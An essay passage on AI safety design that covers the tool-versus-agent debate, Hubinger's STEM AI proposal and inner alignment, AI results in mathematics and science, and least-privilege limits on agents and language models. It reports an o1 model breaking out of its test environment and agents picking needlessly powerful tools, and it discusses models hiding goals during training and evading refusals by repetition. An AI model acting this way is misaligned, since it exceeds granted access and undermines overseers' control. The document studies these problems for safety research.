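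Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where each human player has a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. As the programs got better, the humans mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. Gwern wrote that by about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. A system that acts can also be more useful than one that only advises. People who ask for directions want to arrive, so a car that drives them there is more useful than a map.

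Gwern thought the other half of the argument, about intelligence, mattered more. An AI that can choose actions can also choose what to look at, how long to think, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. For example, an AI that has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range, would need on the order of a thousand tests if the temperatures were random. If it picked each temperature itself, it could halve the remaining range with each test and finish in about ten.

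AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a larger example of the same thing. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. Data from experts also lacks examples of the stupidest mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a tool trained on that data may be unable to respond sensibly after one.

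*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also offers a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and it leaves out accidents. An agent that can match a tool can also do damage that the tool can't, and whether buyers care depends on who pays for the damage. Gwern accepted that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power, and that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

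Even an AI built only to make plans may end up acting as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that looks for the best plan given its owner's resources. The most effective of those resources may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out.

#### What a defender of services can say

Much of this doesn't conflict with Drexler, who never said that agents were useless. Many of Gwern's "actions" pose little danger. A program that chooses which photograph to learn from next isn't pursuing a goal in the outside world. A system can also do more than give advice without being free to act without limits. Trading software, for example, makes thousands of decisions a day on its own, but it can only choose from a short list of permitted trades.

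The system that chooses the data also doesn't have to be the one that learns from it. A development service could pick the ten temperatures, and the finished tool would benefit without being able to run experiments. Others have argued that agents will get most of their intelligence from large models trained to predict fixed data, with a fairly thin layer of agency on top.

The economic argument against bounded services is harder to answer. A bounded service can help someone who wants a bridge, but someone who only wants more money has reason to prefer an agent that earns it without supervision. Drexler called money-maximisers a particularly difficult problem. In a conflict between AI systems, the side that waits for a human committee to decide may also lose, though rules that people approve beforehand would reduce the delay.

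### The record by 2026

Drexler's worst mistake was failing to anticipate general models. He asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training a single system on radically different tasks, and found it hard to imagine what such generality could mean across all human knowledge. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years later, says that he neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model for each task. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and thought Yudkowsky's expectations from 2017 had held up better.

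The general-purpose models of late 2026 still have all the abilities that Drexler expected training to remove, so a translation service built on such a model is narrow only because of its instructions and access. Drexler has conceded that language models weaken, though not decisively, his claim that a single general system would be more complicated to build, and that they may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He now stresses that general ability makes it easy to fill specialised roles.

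Drexler's separation of learning from competence has lasted much better. Developers still train a model and then release a fixed version. But a fixed model can learn a new task from examples in its instructions, and an agent that keeps notes can carry what it learned into later work. Developers who want Drexler's kind of control therefore have to limit the notes as well as freeze the model. Sutton's plan for agents that never stop learning would eliminate the separation.

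Drexler was also largely right about how AI research would be automated. AI does much of the research at the leading laboratories, and models help select and write the data that trains their successors. Much as he described, this work passes through many programs, training runs and people, and no system had to redesign itself in secret. He was less right about the kind of AI that would do it, because most of the systems are general models acting as agents rather than narrow tools.

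Gwern's forecast about demand came true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, says that laboratories are trying to make AI act as an agent because users want it and it makes business sense. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The page is advocacy, but the companies' products support its point about demand. Gwern had stressed a slightly different route to agents, however. Language models got most of their knowledge by predicting text they had no part in choosing, and reinforcement learning came afterwards. Gwern has written that the danger of agents arising inside tools seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only on prediction, turned out to imitate agents so well.

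In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler takes the same developments as support for his view. He says that systems with many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products organize work on assigned tasks without pursuing goals of their own. Drexler is judging his own forecast here, and whether it came true depends partly on definitions. An agent that spends a day on a piece of software has a bounded task, as Drexler wanted, but it also makes hundreds of decisions that nobody reviews, as Gwern expected.

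Large teams of agents, in which some plan, some do the work and some check it, look more like Drexler's proposal than a lone superintelligence does. But the agents in a team are often copies of one model with different instructions. Because they have the same training, they probably miss many of the same errors, so three reviewers may catch little more than one. Developers could use models from rival companies, though these have also learned from much of the same text.

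Some specialisation has survived, including inside general models. Drexler described a 2017 translation system that sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. Their specialities developed during training and weren't assigned by anyone. Many large language models now have a similar design. The small networks tend to divide the work by patterns in the text, so a developer usually can't remove a model's knowledge of chemistry by taking one out. Separate systems also survive where a task has its own kind of data and a clear test of success. Systems that predict protein shapes, for example, learned from sequences and structures, and can't hold a conversation.

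## STEM AI and the record of specialised systems in mathematics and science

Systems that predict protein shapes are narrow because their developers gave them little else to learn. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, considered extending this approach to science as a whole. One of the proposals he compared is "STEM AI", a single powerful model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. It would be much broader than a protein predictor but would know almost nothing about people.

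### How STEM AI would work

The developers would need problems that don't involve people, such as finding a molecule that binds to one protein and not to others. While the model learned to solve them, the developers would inspect it with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing. They would check that its computations concern only the technical subjects in its "sandbox".

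Even technical problems contain clues about the people who set them, as Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out, so choosing the problems is not enough. An inspector could halt the training on finding that the model was representing the laboratory's staff when it was supposed to be comparing catalysts. This inspection would require much better tools than are now available. Researchers can find many individual concepts inside a large model, but certifying that a whole subject is missing is much harder.

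Hubinger took the reason for the restriction from Kumar and Garrabrant, who argued that a model that can't predict people well is less able to trick them. Developers could attempt his version with ordinary machine learning, but it isn't minimal in Yudkowsky's sense. Someone who wanted one kind of molecular machine wouldn't need a model that also knew number theory, and would train one on a smaller set of problems.

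### Four tests

Hubinger judged all 11 proposals by the same four criteria, two for safety and two for competitiveness. He used both kinds because a proposal to do nothing would be quite safe but wouldn't help.

A training objective is outer aligned if developers would like a model that really was trying to do as well as possible by it. Hubinger thought STEM AI's objective would probably fail this test, because the best possible problem-solver would come into conflict with people through instrumental convergence. This standard is harsh, since the perfect strategy under almost any scoring system may be to tamper with the score, and a model that is far from perfect may never find that strategy. Hubinger thought STEM AI might still be aligned overall if its developers could prevent such plans from forming in practice.

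Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that tries to achieve the objective. A model rewarded for proofs might learn the goal of producing proofs, or it might learn a different goal and produce proofs only because that gets it through training. In the second case, its developers might not notice until the model had a chance to pursue its real goal.

Hubinger suggested two ways to prevent this. Developers could try to keep the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, so that it only makes predictions. Or they could permit such searches but ensure that they are "myopic", meaning that the model chooses each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's consequences. A myopic prover would give the proof that best met the standard, even if another proof would persuade its developers to buy it more computers. Hubinger hoped that either condition would be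 easier to enforce if the model did not represent humans, since a model that represents agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

A ban on internal search seems hard to reconcile with engineering work. To find the lightest beam that will hold a given load, a model has to compare options and pick the best. In discussing a related proposal, Hubinger suspected that any model able to answer questions about the best action must be running some kind of search. Myopia therefore looks like the more realistic condition for a model that has to invent things, if developers can learn to verify it.

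A training method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. In 2020, Hubinger thought that whether STEM AI met this standard depended on how hard technical problems would prove for machine learning compared with other subjects, such as language. Machine learning had already made good progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but it was unclear how far that progress would go.

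Performance competitiveness means that the finished AI could do what people want advanced AI for. A model confined to technical problems can't run a company or teach a class, but Hubinger thought advances in areas like protein folding and nanotechnology could easily be worth more than anything else AI might provide. These advances could also give the developer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could oppose it, which the developer could use to invest heavily in aligning more general systems.

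Hubinger listed three ways a safe AI could reduce the danger from other AIs. It could show how to build safe systems, help with alignment research, or provide a decisive strategic advantage. STEM AI can't do alignment research, and a safe model that knows nothing about people is of limited use as an example to someone building a model that knows about them. That leaves the strategic advantage, so the case for STEM AI depends heavily on something like a pivotal act.

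### Unconfined successors and the next AI

A model that never processes information about anything outside its sandbox may still create another model that does. Suppose its developers ask for a faster way to solve a large family of equations. A good answer might be a learning program, and designing one is a mathematical problem inside the sandbox. Once somebody runs that program on other data, it could learn about anything, including people. The transparency tools would have found nothing wrong, because the original model never processed information about anything outside the sandbox.

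Hubinger noted that every alignment method has trouble extending its guarantees to any further models that the original model creates, but he considered the problem especially bad for STEM AI. Developers could leave machine learning out of the training problems, but much of machine learning is statistics, calculus and optimisation, which a STEM AI would need for ordinary engineering. They could also restrict the form of the output, for instance to computer-checked proofs, though a model that can only supply proofs is much less useful for designing machines.

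The other weakness Hubinger named is that STEM AI can't help to align the AI that comes after it, which made it unique among his 11 proposals. Aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI's safety comes from not doing so. Its inventions might also make dangerous AI easier to build. If it designed chips that cut the cost of a training run from $10 billion to $1 billion, many more groups could afford one without knowing any more about alignment. Hubinger called this a "vulnerable world" situation, using Bostrom's term for a world whose technology has made its own destruction likely. He thought developers might avoid it by using the model to work on inventions that could help with alignment, such as running human brains as software, but he was quite unsure whether that would work.

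This weakness would matter little to Yudkowsky, who wanted a first AGI to avoid psychology and AI programming anyway, and wanted people to work on alignment themselves after a pivotal act. Hubinger's objection is much stronger if the developer plans to sell the model's inventions and build a more general system a few years later.

### AlphaProof, a specialised prover

Mathematics is the best place to check Hubinger's question about training competitiveness, because developers have tried both approaches on similar problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a specialised system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training:

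1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next word fragment in about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps taken from a library of proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A translator based on Gemini, Google's general language model, turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations were still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them like any other statement.
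4. AlphaProof worked on these problems by trial and error, searching through possible proof steps. Lean checked the results, and the network learned from its successes. This stage took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them until it can solve the original. This resembles the successor problem in a small and harmless way, because the system produces a new version of its network to answer a question. People designed the procedure, however, and Lean limits its output.

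Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, and took two to three days on each. It failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. A second specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and this was the first time AI had reached the level of any medal.

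AlphaProof was probably the closest anyone had come by then to building a small STEM AI. Its training text was all code and mathematics, and its only possible actions were steps in a proof. It still depended on a general model for more than translating its training problems. All three Olympiad problems it solved required finding an answer and then proving it. Hubert and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones before attempting full proofs of the rest.

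This dependence doesn't necessarily count against the minimality principle. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already publicly available, and it could not have proved these theorems by itself. A general model too weak to be dangerous might help developers build a much stronger narrow one. But the narrow model would then pick up some of the general model's knowledge from the problems it wrote, and someone would have to check what that knowledge included.

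Extra computing power helped AlphaProof, though with diminishing returns. It solved 33.2% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry with an average of two minutes on one chip per problem, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days per problem, about 360,000 times as much. Hubert and colleagues saw a different obstacle to research mathematics, which is that researchers often have to invent new concepts, while contest problems use a known, fixed library of them.

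### General models take the lead

A year later, at the 2025 Olympiad, Google entered a general language model. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points and a gold medal. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, with no translation into Lean, within the 4.5 hours that students get for each session.

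However, Google had given the model extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving and other multi-step problems. The model also had access to a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

OpenAI reached the same score with an apparently even more general model. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company had reached this result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power while the model was answering. The model had no tools or internet access. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said it had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder.

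The same article reports that several leading general models already on the market, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, fell short of a bronze medal on the 2025 problems. Being general was therefore not enough, and the new training methods evidently mattered a lot. Specialised systems could have used those methods too, and specialised provers were also improving. The start-up Harmonic announced a gold-medal-level result on the same problems, with proofs in Lean. By mid-2025 specialised systems had lost their lead in contest mathematics, but they were not far behind.

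#### The results of 2026

The gap became much clearer when AI moved from contests to open research problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a question about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports that OpenAI described the model as an internal general-purpose reasoning model. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

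General models also took over formal proof, which had been AlphaProof's speciality. In August, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that the agents worked largely on their own for eleven days, and that the only mathematics people wrote was the one line stating the goal. The company describes their underlying model as a "general-purpose internal research model", roughly comparable to a Claude model it sells.

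OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem needs more interpretation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

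OpenAI ran groups of agents on different versions of the question, some trying to prove that the breakdown happens and others that it doesn't. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra, a general model, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

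In this account, OpenAI describes the model behind the agents as a new internal model, still in training, with unprecedented results on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics". The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. OpenAI does not call the model "general-purpose", but these details suggest a general language model. OpenAI might still have given it extra mathematical training, as Google did with Gemini in 2025.

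A rival pair openly used general products. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). In November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that other mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

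### Why mathematics favoured general models

One reason is that general models can use what mathematicians have already written. The approach that worked on Navier–Stokes came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a fluid motion from infinitely many layers that are harmless individually but together cause a breakdown. Their version needed an outside force too irregular for the official problem. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work and found ways to make the force smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

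Agents that could read research papers had access to this idea from the beginning. AlphaProof could use only ideas from its training or its Lean library, or ones it found by trial and error. Developers could include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in a STEM AI's training data, since the papers contain little about people. But developers can't know in advance which papers will matter, and the more of the human literature they include, the closer they come to training a general model.

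The human contribution may also include unpublished work. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the drafts, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Checkable answers help both specialised and general systems. Lean gave AlphaProof a reliable reward for millions of problems, and it gives people a reason to trust a general model's proof even if nobody could read it in full. AlphaProof's advantage over a general model that wrote its proofs in English was that Lean guaranteed its work was correct, but a general model that writes Lean has the same advantage. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, though for most famous theorems the statement is much shorter than the proof.

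General models also have more money behind them. A company can spread the cost of a general model over all its customers, so mathematicians benefit from training that programmers and office workers paid for. Few people would pay for a system that only proves theorems. Because the budgets are so different, the record can't show how a specialised system would have done with equal spending.

### Proteins, genomes and hurricanes

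Specialised systems have kept their lead over general models better in biology and weather forecasting. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions for most proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, and from a much larger number of sequences. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. General language models at the time of the test could not do anything similar.

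Genome models extend the method from proteins to DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in trillions of letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, even though its training data included no medical text, or any other writing from which it could learn how people think.

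AI weather models learn from decades of measurements of temperature, wind and pressure. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a specialised Google DeepMind model predicted the tracks of storms more accurately than the leading physics-based models. Training such a system on books would improve it very little. Books contain explanations of why hurricanes turn, but the information needed to predict where a particular hurricane will go is mostly in the measurements.

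Mathematicians publish their methods, so a model trained on text learns how to find proofs as well as what people have proved. The main difference with proteins seems to be that nobody has written down a method for working out a protein's shape in their head. That knowledge had to come from large sets of measurements, and a system built for that kind of data was the natural way to extract it. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting also have clear tests, since a laboratory can measure the protein and forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that follows.

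General agents are also becoming capable in biology by using specialised systems as tools. In the Virtual Lab, a project led from Stanford University, agents based on the general model GPT-4o designed antibody fragments against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose the approach and wrote code that combined AlphaFold with other specialised programs. The specialised systems still made the hardest predictions, but the agents decided which predictions to make. Laboratory tests found two promising designs.

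Once a narrow system is public, anybody with a general agent can have its abilities as well, which is a problem for a developer hoping to stay ahead with it. The developer could keep the system secret, as MIRI wanted, but would then lose the scientific collaboration and public data on which AlphaFold was built.

### Could a limited system arrive first?

AlphaFold shows that a limited system can do something important before any general system can. In contest mathematics, AlphaProof led general systems by about a year, which is longer than the six months Yudkowsky feared would separate the first AGI from the next. If a pivotal act had needed only abilities in which specialised systems led, a careful developer might have had time to carry it out.

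Nobody could have relied on such a lead, however, because people were very bad at predicting how long it would last. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. He also reports that a panel of forecasters with excellent records gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Anthropic was surprised too. In August, Claude had greatly improved a known result about the hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, but Alpöge announced his full proof three months later.

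None of these achievements is a pivotal act. Arbital had given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a non-pivotal event. The proof, better hurricane forecasts and protein structures have done nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Designing molecular machines, the usual example of a pivotal task, may suit specialised systems less well than protein folding did. There is no database of working nanomachines comparable to the 170,000 known structures available for protein folding. People can't check a design as easily as a proof, and much of the relevant knowledge is in physics and chemistry papers. An accurate simulator could change this, because a specialised system could practise on simulated designs as AlphaProof practised on formal problems. But the system would also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, so its results would depend heavily on the simulator's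 quality.

The record also does little to resolve Yudkowsky's doubt about whether deep mathematical ability comes without other abilities. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Claude's proof required nothing like that, but Yudkowsky still saw it as a grave warning and called the theorem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thought he might be right, but also thought the intelligence involved might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

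If skill in mathematics doesn't bring many other abilities with it, a powerful STEM AI should be easier to build. Claude can't settle whether it does, because it learned about people and much else before it proved anything. AlphaProof is better evidence, but only about school and undergraduate contests. A proper test would need a model that reached the level of the 2026 results after training only on technical problems, and no such model produced any of that year's most famous proofs.

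## Least privilege, from operating systems to language models

The leading AI systems are general, so a developer who wants to limit one will often start with a model that can do far more than any single job requires. Computer security has a similar problem, because many programs share a computer that holds every user's files. Its rule is that each program should be able to use only the files it needs, and engineers have spent half a century working out how to enforce this.

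*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In an airline's booking system, for example, reservation agents need to make and cancel bookings, and gate staff also need to print the passenger list. The airline may want to withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to a manager.

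The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, because a faulty program can harm only what it has access to. It also reduces the work of auditing, because if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have to check only the few programs that hold it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about accidents and errors, but the same limit applies to an attacker who takes over a program. They thought a design that violates one of their principles deserves a careful review, which may find that the violation doesn't matter.

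### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a program with too much access. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file called STAT, so Tymshare's engineers let it write to any file in STAT's directory.

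Users could also specify a file to receive debugging information. One user specified the company's billing file, BILL, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data with debugging information.

The compiler needed to write to only one file in that directory but had permission to write to all of them. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a token that identifies a particular file and permits its use. The compiler would hold a token for STAT, and users would supply a token for the file where they wanted their debugging information. A user without access to BILL would have no token for that file.

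Later engineers applied the rule to much larger programs. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided up OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Until then, a single bug anywhere in it could give an attacker complete control of the machine. They moved all network communication into a process with no special privileges, which must send a request to a small privileged "monitor" for anything sensitive, such as checking a password. About two thirds of the code then ran without privileges, so only the remaining third needed an intensive audit. The change would have contained several earlier security holes, and it contained others that were unknown at the time. It caused no noticeable slowdown.

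### Tools, requests and computation

Developers can apply the rule to an AI by limiting the tools and data it may use, the requests that reach a strong model, or what the network itself can compute.

#### Tools and data

Limiting an agent's tools is closest to what Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one software project. It needs two tools that can read that project and none that can change it.

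*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends least privilege beyond the choice of tools to the details of each action (such as who receives a payment, and how much), the amount of data that comes back, and the authority an agent passes on to its helpers. Agents are useful because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad access at the start.

It matters whether one minimises the number of tools or the power they give. *OverAct* (2026) defines the ideal as the smallest number of tools sufficient for the request. Counting alone would favour one tool with total control over two read-only tools, though *OverAct* also requires that the user's words directly call for each tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks tools by how much power they give, and counts a choice as excessive if the model has not yet tried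 a weaker tool that would do the job.

Researchers tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three modest tools and three more powerful ones, and any one of the six was enough. Six of the models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, all now superseded, stayed below 10%. Models chose powerful tools more often after temporary faults such as lost connections. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but chose one in 13 more after one modest tool had failed and in another 35 after two had failed. Extra training reduced the problem considerably, but a developer still can't just trust an agent to limit itself. Most systems therefore enforce the limit outside the model, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool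 Selection?* (2026).

#### Requests

A developer with a strong model and a weaker one can reserve the strong one for people and tasks that need it, for instance by keeping requests about AI research away from it. This depends on recognising which requests are dangerous, and somebody can break a forbidden project into harmless-looking questions. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the ideal version would give different users separately trained models with different abilities, but training and running so many models costs too much.

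#### Computation

Filters and trained refusals leave the ability in place. If a model gives a forbidden answer in one of every 1,000 independent attempts, someone who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting it. This is one reason to limit what the network itself can do, so that no number of attempts will produce the answer.

### Least-privilege language models

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose setting a language model's privilege separately for each request. They define privilege as the internal computation that the model can reach while it produces an answer. Raising a control, g, can add available computations but never remove them, and the highest setting restores the original model. A low setting is meant to give users a weaker model, unlike a refusal, in which a strong model withholds its answer.

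The system has three parts:

- A monitor gathers signals about the request, such as its wording, the user's role or how uncertain the model is.
- An allocator uses those signals to choose a value of g.
- An enforcer applies that value inside the network.

The allocator should use as little privilege as it can, on average, while keeping the model useful enough:

minimise E[g(x)] subject to E[score] ≥ u₀

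Here x is a request, the score measures how well the model handles it from 0 to 1, and u₀ is the average score the developer requires. Suppose 90% of requests need a setting of 100 and the rest need 1,000. A developer who wants one setting that works for every request has to choose 1,000. An allocator that can tell the requests apart uses an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 190.

That average could be a misleading measure of safety. If the allocator uses only difficulty, a hard question about making a weapon gets the full 1,000, just as a hard question about bridges does. Allocation also has to depend on who is asking and why.

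#### How the enforcer shrinks a network

A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, called matrices. The enforcer limits the rank of these matrices, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix's output can vary. Rauba and colleagues write each matrix W as a sum of factor pairs, each made of a column Bᵢ multiplied by a row Aᵢ. At setting g, the network uses only the first g pairs:

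W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the effect. Let the column B₁ be (2, 2) and the row A₁ be (1, 1), and let B₂ and A₂ both be (1, −1). With a semicolon between the rows, the two settings give:

W(1) = [2 2; 2 2]

W(2) = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1] = [3 1; 1 3]

At the full setting, the input (5, 3) produces (18, 14) and the input (3, 5) produces (14, 18), so later parts of the network can determine which number was larger. At a setting of 1, both inputs produce (16, 16). This output still depends on the total of the two numbers, but later parts of the network can't determine from it alone which was larger. At a setting of 0, the output is always (0, 0). In a real network, information can also bypass a matrix, so a developer may have to reduce the rank in many places.

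Simply cutting factor pairs from a finished model ruins it, because it was not trained to work without them. Rauba and colleagues therefore train the model further. At each step they measure its errors at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, and adjust the factors to reduce both. The matrices keep their outer dimensions, so they still fit the rest of the network.

### What the experiments found

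Rauba and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, three small models with between half a billion and just over a billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a string of brackets was balanced, whether one string was longer than another, and whether a string contained a given sequence of letters. As the rank fell, the models kept solving easy problems but did worse on hard ones.

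They then compared five ways of setting the rank. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on finding a sequence of letters, averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%:

| How the rank was set | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 100% | 896 |
| Always the lowest | 78% | 56 |
| One fixed rank, chosen beforehand | 93% | 299 |
| Raised step by step while the model was uncertain | 90% | 178 |
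| Raised straight to the highest if the model was uncertain | 90% | 353 |

Raising the rank step by step used about 40% less privilege than the fixed rank, but it was three percentage points less accurate, so part of the saving came from doing the job less well. It also required running the model several times on difficult problems.

Llama-3.2-1B was 96% to 98% accurate on all three tasks at its lowest rank, 128 out of 2,048. That is good for usefulness but worrying for security, because cutting the rank by 94% removed hardly any of the skill. Rank is a poor measure of what a model can do, and Rauba and colleagues call it only a proxy.

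#### Removing chemistry

For safety, it matters more whether the method can remove one subject and leave the others. Rauba and colleagues tested this with exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Lowering the rank at a single place in Qwen2.5-0.5B usually made no measurable difference, but at a few places it lowered scores in particular subjects. A search program then tried combinations of these places, favouring those that lowered the chemistry score and heavily penalising any that lowered another subject's score by more than one percentage point.

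The search found settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little damage to the other subjects. Rauba and colleagues call their evidence for selective control "overwhelming", which seems too strong for a test of a small model on five subjects. Multiple-choice scores can't show whether the model lost its knowledge of chemistry or just had more trouble using it.

#### Loss or refusal

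Another experiment addressed that problem directly, using brackets rather than chemistry. Rauba and colleagues told Pythia-1B to refuse to answer and instead write a poem about the moon. They then trained a probe, a simple program that looks for the correct answer in the network's internal activity.

At ranks of 512 and above, the model's answers were little better than chance, as instructed, but the probe could recover the right answer nearly as often as the model normally gave it, so the model still had the skill it was refusing to use. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe also did little better than chance, which suggests that the skill was gone.

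This is the best evidence that a low rank does something a refusal doesn't, but it comes from one very simple task, and the probe examined only the network's last layer. The skill also survived until the rank was very low. In the comparison of policies, Pythia-1B still judged brackets with 87% accuracy at a rank of 128 out of 2,048. If dangerous skills are as hard to remove, a developer may have to give up most of a model's usefulness to get rid of them.

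### Files can be separated more easily than skills

An operating system can deny a program access to one file without affecting the others. Removing a single ability from a language model is harder, because the same weights may help with chemistry, cooking and medicine. Yudkowsky gives the example that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

Even defining a privilege is harder in machine learning than in ordinary security, where it is a specific action, such as writing to BILL. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied a case where a user sends a company an encoded photograph for one purpose, such as checking the user's identity, and wants the encoding to reveal nothing else. They defined a privilege as the ability to infer a particular fact. They proved that if the correct answer always involves some uncertainty,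 any encoding that is useful for its task must also reveal a comparable amount about something else, however the developers train the system that produces it.

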